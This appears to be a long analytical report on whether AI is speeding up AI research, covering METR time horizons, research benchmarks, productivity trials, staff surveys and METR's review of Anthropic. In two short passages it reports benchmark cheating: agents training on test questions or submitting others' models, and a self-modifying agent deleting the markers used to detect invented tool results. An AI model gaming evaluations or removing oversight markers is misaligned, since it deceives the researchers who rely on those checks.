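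*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next revision, published on November 20, which uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, which has not happened yet. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 40 hours, about a working week, as her 80th percentile.

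If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month around the middle of 2027 and a working year around the middle of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' original trend put month-long tasks as late as 2030. The human times for most of the new long tasks are estimates, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the trend.

### Benchmarks closer to AI research

METR's suite is mostly general software work. Other benchmarks imitate particular parts of a machine-learning researcher's job, such as reproducing other people's results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to get the code to run and answer questions about the output, and it passes only if every answer is right. *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is much harder because the agent has to write the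 code itself to reproduce one of 20 recent machine-learning papers. A language model grades the attempt against a checklist that the paper's authors helped to write. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 items in total.

Two benchmarks score agents on the quality of their results rather than on how faithfully they reproduce existing work. *MLE-bench*, by Chan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won a medal. METR's *RE-Bench*, by Wijk and colleagues (2024), has seven open-ended problems, such as making chip-level code run faster. On each problem, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1, but an agent can score higher than 1.

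*PostTrainBench*, by Rank and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing whether AI can build AI. An agent gets ten hours, one H100 chip and a small language model that has had only its first stage of training. The agent must find or make training data, choose a method and train the model to do well on a given test, such as one in mathematics or coding. The agent's score is the trained model's average result.

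| Benchmark | Human comparison | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest level) | The papers' own results; no timed baseline | 21% in 2024; 95% in December 2025, after regrading by hand |
| PaperBench | 41% on three papers after 48 hours, by people with or studying for machine-learning PhDs | 27% on the same three papers in 2025 |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle's medal thresholds | 17% in 2024; 56% in January 2026 |
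| RE-Bench | 61 experts, in 71 attempts of eight hours | Four times the experts' score with two hours each, slightly behind with eight, half their score with 32 (2024) |
| PostTrainBench | 51% for the developers' own finished versions of the same models | 23% in early 2026 |

These AI results all come from older models, and those for PaperBench and RE-Bench are too old to indicate what AI can do now. RE-Bench has since become part of METR's nearly exhausted suite. The 2024 RE-Bench result is still useful because it showed that agents made quick early gains and then stalled while people kept improving. The growth in time horizons suggests that agents now stall much later.

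The PostTrainBench comparison is hard on the agents, which get ten hours on one chip, while the developers had large teams and far more computing time. Agents already beat the developers on narrow goals. One trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had to make a model that was good at many things at once, which Lambert considers the hardest part of the work. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already trained. A lab that automated its research would have to catch every case of such cheating.

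### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the question of acceleration

Benchmarks like CORE-Bench can go from hard to solved in little more than a year, so no single one can track progress for long. Epoch AI links many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose method Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

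score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch collects the available scores and finds the values of C, D and a that fit them best. No model needs to have taken every test. If an old and a new benchmark share enough models, their difficulties can go on one scale, and so can models that never took the same test.

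Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives them scores of 27% and 73%. A steady rise in the index means steady progress on the kinds of benchmark people have chosen to build, most of which have checkable answers, but usefulness to a lab may not rise as steadily.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the index and three other measures to look for a change of pace since 2023. The others are METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can nearly always match past data, so Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data only and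 compared its predictions with later releases. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

The ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

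Epoch's study is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but only weak evidence that a feedback loop caused it. The timing suggests that a new training method was the cause, and AI was doing little of the labs' research then. If a feedback loop were speeding up progress more and more, the line for reasoning models should be getting steeper. Epoch could not tell whether it was, because several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data almost as well as the two straight lines did. The study also ended in April 2026, before most of the year's strongest models came out.

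### Systems that have improved parts of AI development

Benchmark scores help predict how useful AI systems will be, but a few systems have already delivered improvements. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which works on any problem for which people can write a scoring program. Users supply that program and a first solution, and mark the parts of the code that may change. Gemini models then propose edits, and build further edits on the best versions.

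Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that one such search found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Another made an important piece of code in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve took days to find that optimization, which would have taken engineers months.

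Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this improves the system that found the improvement, but the 1% gain is small. It equals about three days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months. People chose the problems, decided what counted as better, and checked the results before Google used them.

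The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, changes the agent instead. It is named after an older theoretical design, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own code, for example by adding a better file editor or a step that compares several solutions. The system tests the new version on a coding benchmark and, if the version still works, adds it to an archive from which it picks agents to modify next. Weak versions can stay in the archive because they sometimes lead to good ones later.

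After 80 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14% to 31% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. A better coding agent should also be better at editing its own code, so these gains are recursive in a stricter sense than AlphaEvolve's. But the language model inside the agent never changed, and neither did the human-written procedure for choosing and testing new versions, so the system could only get more out of a fixed model. When the goal was to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had not run, one version cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

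### Research work outside the tests

In all of these cases people chose the problem and could score the answer. METR's November update includes two tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which is part of METR's own job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two verdicts seem somewhat inconsistent, but they suggest rapid improvement to somewhere near the minimum standard. In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

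AI models have struggled with unclear goals since METR's first study, which rated tasks by how messy they were. No model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have this weakness. On an open-ended research task in June, Claude Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

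The gap between benchmark-based estimates and performance on work inside AI labs may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares success rates on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons estimated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One comparison implies that OpenAI's internal horizon is only about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October.

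The long horizons in this comparison are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and Naam has little data from Anthropic. Employees may also give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about a year and a half at the recent pace. A forecast that treats METR's horizon as the length of real research work an AI can do could be too early by at least that long.

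The test tasks are also shorter than many lines of research, which can take months and have goals that change as results come in. Even METR's new suite supports claims only about tasks of roughly a week. In June, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time and information to be confident.

The tests also use little computing power. PostTrainBench allows ten hours on one chip, far less than a frontier training run uses. Researchers have to predict from small trials which ideas will still work at full scale, and a wrong guess can waste weeks of computing time. No public benchmark measures that skill, because no outside tester could afford the experiments.

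## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up its users

Timing people at their ordinary work, with and without AI, is a more direct way to measure how much it speeds up research. METR has done this twice with programmers. In the first trial, AI slowed them down, though they believed it had sped them up. By the second, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the results hard to trust. Most of the recent figures, including Anthropic's, therefore come from asking people how much faster they think AI makes them.

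### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were fixed before the toss, splitting one job into several or writing longer code with AI could not inflate the result.

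The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. That saving would mean working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but they actually worked at 0.84 times. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

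The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They were also working on code they knew extremely well, in projects with strict standards, where AI help is probably worth least. The gap between what they believed and what happened still matters, because METR knows of no other study that compares a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure.

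### Why the follow-up probably missed the largest gains

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports that returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups therefore worked at about 1.2 and 1.04 times their normal speed, though both intervals include zero effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gains were probably larger.

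METR's trial understates how much time AI saves if programmers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. They have a reason to do so, because each task they enter has an even chance of having to be done by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to three hours and the other five to one hour. AI reduces the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of 50%. If the programmer enters only the first five tasks, the trial records a saving of only 25%. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had withheld tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

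People who refuse to take part remove all of their tasks from the study, and they are probably the ones who expect the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing. Some who did take part left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, the average time without AI looks too short, which further reduces the measured time saving.

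Trials can also miss the time saved by running agents in parallel. For example, a programmer with two tasks that would each take two hours by hand might give one to an agent, do the other while waiting, and finish both in two hours. If the programmer records two hours for each task, the trial will show no time saved, even though output has doubled.

Nobody knows how large these biases are in total. METR thinks the missing people and tasks were a minority, which would limit the bias, but the missing people include the heaviest users of AI, who are probably most like the staff of an AI lab. The trial is reasonable evidence that AI had stopped slowing experienced programmers down by late 2025, but very weak evidence of how much it helped them.

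A cheaper method gave much higher numbers. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times as long. But the method covers only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, and it counts tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

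### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median gains were only 1.4 to 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

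The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other nine-tenths. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher did them 3.9 times as fast. But the researcher would not have built the website without AI, and if it matters little to the research, the gain in value is close to zero.

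Value is the better guide to whether AI research is speeding up, but respondents find it harder to judge and may still have overestimated it. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group, which may be because they are better calibrated or because their work is different. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample could also over-represent enthusiasts.

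### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic found in 2025 that its engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% boost in productivity. Its *Claude at Work Survey* asked how Claude currently affected their productivity and offered ranges such as 20–40% more work done in the same time. The company has since polled staff about individual models.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported productivity |
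|---|---|---|
| Claude at Work, 2025 | 132 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130, polled on Slack | 4 times (geometric mean) |

The reported figure later rose to about 12 times for models used only inside the company. This figure is the hardest to check because outsiders cannot try those models.

The rows are not directly comparable, because the people, the questions and the type of average changed. Another Anthropic survey, of power users, gave a median of 2 but a mean above 3, according to a forum post by wunan. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean about as much as a new model does.

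METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the 16-person survey that Anthropic relied on to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The wording also hinted at the answer Anthropic expected, because the question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people who initially gave higher answers, and counted one of them as a no even though that person never directly answered the question.

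These flaws would make the model look weaker than it was, whereas self-reported uplift probably makes it look stronger. METR's broader objection, that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work, applies to both. METR also guesses that Anthropic's staff answer the productivity question by imagining doing today's tasks without AI. If so, their answers would include the full 30-fold saving on the researcher's website.

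Ryan Greenblatt made a similar complaint about the Mythos figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Redwood is a non-profit that works on AI safety. When the figure came out, Anthropic had not published the wording of the question, though it later gave more details. Greenblatt points out that "4x" could mean at least three things:

- AI is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster without it, which is a labour uplift of 4.
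- AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is a much smaller gain.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which says little about progress if much of that work was of low value.

His own low-confidence guess was a labour uplift of about 1.55. If he came to believe the true uplift was 4, he would move his median date for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

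Staff could honestly report large savings on particular tasks while their work as a whole speeds up much less. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 59% of Anthropic staff say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. But the question was about tasks that suit AI. If such tasks used to fill half the week and AI doesn't speed up the other half, a fourfold speed-up on them makes the whole week's work only 1.6 times faster, which is close to Greenblatt's guess.

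Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a higher figure without relying on self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to a central estimate of about 2.5 because some of the new code is probably wordier or less useful than the old. Others at METR give those problems more weight. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long for the same function, the uplift falls to about 2.1, and adjusting for less useful code would lower it further.

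### Whether the trend survives the bias

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, argue that self-reports can show how fast AI's coding uplift is growing even if they overstate its size. They treat the reported figures as estimates of uplift and track uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI. By their account, Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Staff may well exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same.

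The argument fails if the exaggeration grows. The table shows how the same two survey results could fit very different trends:

| Assumption about the reports | True uplift at the start | True uplift seven months later | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 1.25 | 4 | 2 months |
| Gain always overstated fourfold | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2 months |
| Accurate at first, gain overstated fourfold later | 1.25 | 1.75 | 4.4 months |
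| Accurate at first, Greenblatt's guess correct later | 1.25 | 1.55 | 6.2 months |

The later rise from 4 to 12 is just as unreliable. The reported gain slightly less than quadrupled, and if the exaggeration doubled over that time, the real gain less than doubled.

If the starting point was 1.5, as in the Claude at Work survey, the gain grew sixfold instead of twelvefold. Mythos Preview was also an unusually strong model for its date, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on a lower current coding uplift of 2 and a longer doubling time of five months, the latter partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. In November, Lifland and colleagues still warned that self-reports may be too optimistic.

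The exaggeration will probably grow. As AI gets cheaper and more capable, people use it for more tasks that they would never have done by hand, which widens the gap between how much faster they work and how much more value they produce. They also have less recent experience of working without AI to compare against. However, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the same employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The trend is therefore probably not entirely imaginary, although more output does not always mean more progress.

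METR's survey offers a partial check because it used the same wording for different dates. Its median respondent estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so uplift minus 1 doubled roughly every seven months. This is much slower than the trend in Anthropic's surveys, and respondents expected growth to slow further, reaching 2.5 times by March 2027. However, they were mostly outside the frontier labs and had to estimate the 2025 figure from memory.

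Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower figure than his staff but described similarly rapid growth. In a February 2026 podcast he put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. At that rate, the speed-up would have doubled every three to four months. If labour and compute matter equally, the twofold median in that month's staff survey would imply a total speed-up of about 40%. Amodei's numbers are also rough impressions, but they suggest that the growth his staff reported is more credible than the level.

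A direct check would require another randomised trial, preferably inside a lab. METR has considered running shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning each participant to work either with or without AI for the whole study. Fixed assignments would stop participants from withholding particular tasks but make recruitment even harder. A lab that believes its staff are several times more productive with AI also has little reason to make some of them work without it.

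## Measurements from inside Anthropic

A lab can also look for a speed-up without running a trial, by comparing how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before AI did much of the work. Outsiders can make just a rough comparison, because they see only the models a company releases. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its unreleased models as well. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic has kept most of the evidence behind those conclusions secret.

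### What METR could see

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists measurements from the separate stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results.

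This was more access than METR had expected, but it had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but it had ten business days to run some of its own tests. The later assessment relies on Anthropic's records and what its staff told METR.

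METR took no payment. Anthropic provided its models for free, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text without METR's consent. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR reports that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped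 a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

### Where the estimate of about two comes from

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could date unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. It compared the growth in scores before and after October 2025. The later growth was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), equivalent to roughly two years' progress at the earlier pace in each year.

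METR's overall judgement also takes the secret evidence into account. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that someone can grade.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
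|---|---|
| AECI, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 unsurprising) |

The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the uncertainty in the result. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing the assumption about difficulty can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

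The assumption matters so much because building an index requires estimating how much harder one benchmark is than another. Suppose last year's best model solved nearly all of an old benchmark and this year's solves half of a new one. The gap between their index scores depends on how much harder the new benchmark is, and only models with middling scores on both give good evidence of that. Anthropic's benchmarks are also getting saturated, so fewer of them can still distinguish between its newest models, whose scores determine the later growth rate.

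### Why all developers together show less acceleration

When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offers two opposing explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, so some of its apparent progress since October 2025 is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing its scores with theirs distorts the picture of its improvement.

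Another possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than the rest of the industry. That would affect how the labs rank, but the 1.4 figure is poor evidence for it. METR had access to Anthropic's internal models, and an acceleration would show first in a company's newest internal models. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up similarly, its public models might not show it yet.

### A lasting change or a single jump

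The faster period is only about a year long, so one unusual model can have a large effect on the measured pace. Suppose a lab's score normally rises by 10 points a year, and an exceptionally large model adds another 10. The score rises by 20 points that year even though the lab is working no faster. A return to 10 points the following year would mean the extra gain was a one-off, while another 20 would mean the pace had doubled.

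Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, could have been a jump of this kind. Mowshowitz doubted this explanation but accepts that the public models alone were consistent with it. The internal models make it much less likely, because adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and after a single jump it should have started to fall back. This is probably the best reason to believe the acceleration is real, but only people with access to Anthropic's data can check it.

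Outsiders can test some of these models after release, but not necessarily all of them. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The measured acceleration depends as much on the starting point as on the recent models. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If AECI normally rose by 12 points a year but by only 10 during the baseline period, a later pace of 19 points a year would look like a 1.9-fold acceleration when the true figure was about 1.6. Choosing October 2025 as the turning point can also exaggerate the acceleration, because splitting a noisy series in hindsight where the change looks sharpest tends to overstate the change.

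Progress across the industry had already sped up once, with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI dates that speed-up to April 2024 and puts it at 90% on its public index. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely within the faster period, and Anthropic's doubling comes on top of the earlier speed-up. But AI was doing little of the research in 2024, when that speed-up happened, so a doubling alone is weak evidence that AI caused it.

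### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are sure the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious rival explanation. Their conclusion deserves a good deal of trust because they had Anthropic's figures for training compute, which outsiders can only guess at.

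Other inputs could still have raised the pace, such as a larger research staff and more compute for experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, which has given it plenty of money for hiring. New training methods could also have raised the pace, as they did in 2024.

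METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Taken at face value, the guess implies that AI has somewhat less than doubled the pace of progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Cotra's method, a 1.7-fold effect requires an initial labour uplift of about 4 to 5.5, compared with 6 to 9 for a full doubling.

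The AECI trend cannot confirm the 80% because it shows only the total acceleration, which has stayed near double. Other causes may have produced much of the acceleration at first and AI most of it now, but the total would look the same without that shift. Showing that AI is responsible requires evidence about how the research is done, and most of what Anthropic redacted is evidence of this kind. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI as the cause.

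The interviews suggest how AI might be responsible. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that writing the code for a new idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI, staff now try far more of them. This could plausibly speed up a lab, although more experiments need more compute. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. For now, then, most of the acceleration would come from people working faster with AI's help. Staff estimated a 12-fold speed-up through emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

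METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important finding for 2027, because the economic models differ mainly on whether scarce compute or harder problems will stop the feedback loop from growing. It is also among the hardest to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Finding no bottleneck also does not show that a feedback loop exists. The published figures show a single faster pace since October 2025, which is evidence of acceleration but does not establish that the acceleration is growing.

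### How much trust the hidden evidence deserves

METR said readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, he argued the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

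His reason for the redactions is believable, since a description of exactly where AI speeds up training would help a competitor. But the redactions leave Anthropic, the company being examined, in control of what the public can see. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It has criticized Anthropic's risk reports before, and according to Mowshowitz, its team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for a reason to announce one.

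Publishing the secret evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. The evidence is a good reason to take an acceleration more seriously than AECI alone would justify, but not to treat the figure of 2 as exact.

### What Anthropic has published about its own automation

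Anthropic has released some data on Claude's role in its research, mostly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The best-known figure is an eightfold rise in code merged per engineer. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Staff disagreed about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

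Success on real tasks is more informative. Anthropic sorted its staff's Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty and had another Claude model judge whether the agent had clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The AI judge may have counted some failures as successes, and employees may have changed what they ask for as the models improved, but these effects probably explain only part of such a steep rise.

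The gains look even larger where the goal is fixed in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic cautions against reading the result as a speed-up in real-world training. Production code probably leaves much less room. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

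Claude also did very well in the April project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The problem suited automation because each idea got a clear score.

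Anthropic has also tried to measure something closer to research taste. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher took an unproductive direction, and asked Claude to propose the next step, showing it only what had happened up to that point. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

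This comparison favours the model, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had made a poor choice. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the person's choice only about 20% of the time. So Claude can often avoid a researcher's mistakes but seldom improves on a good decision. The 13-point rise in five months is still some evidence that Claude's research taste is improving, which would shorten the time between automating a lab's coding and automating its research. But choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what a team should work on for the next six months.

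As these abilities grow, people at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company has more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Automatic review partly solves the first problem. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had checked every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that companies could publish regularly: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. On the first measure, Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. By Anthropic's own count, people therefore still lead most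 of this work, and the company is well short of full recursive self-improvement.

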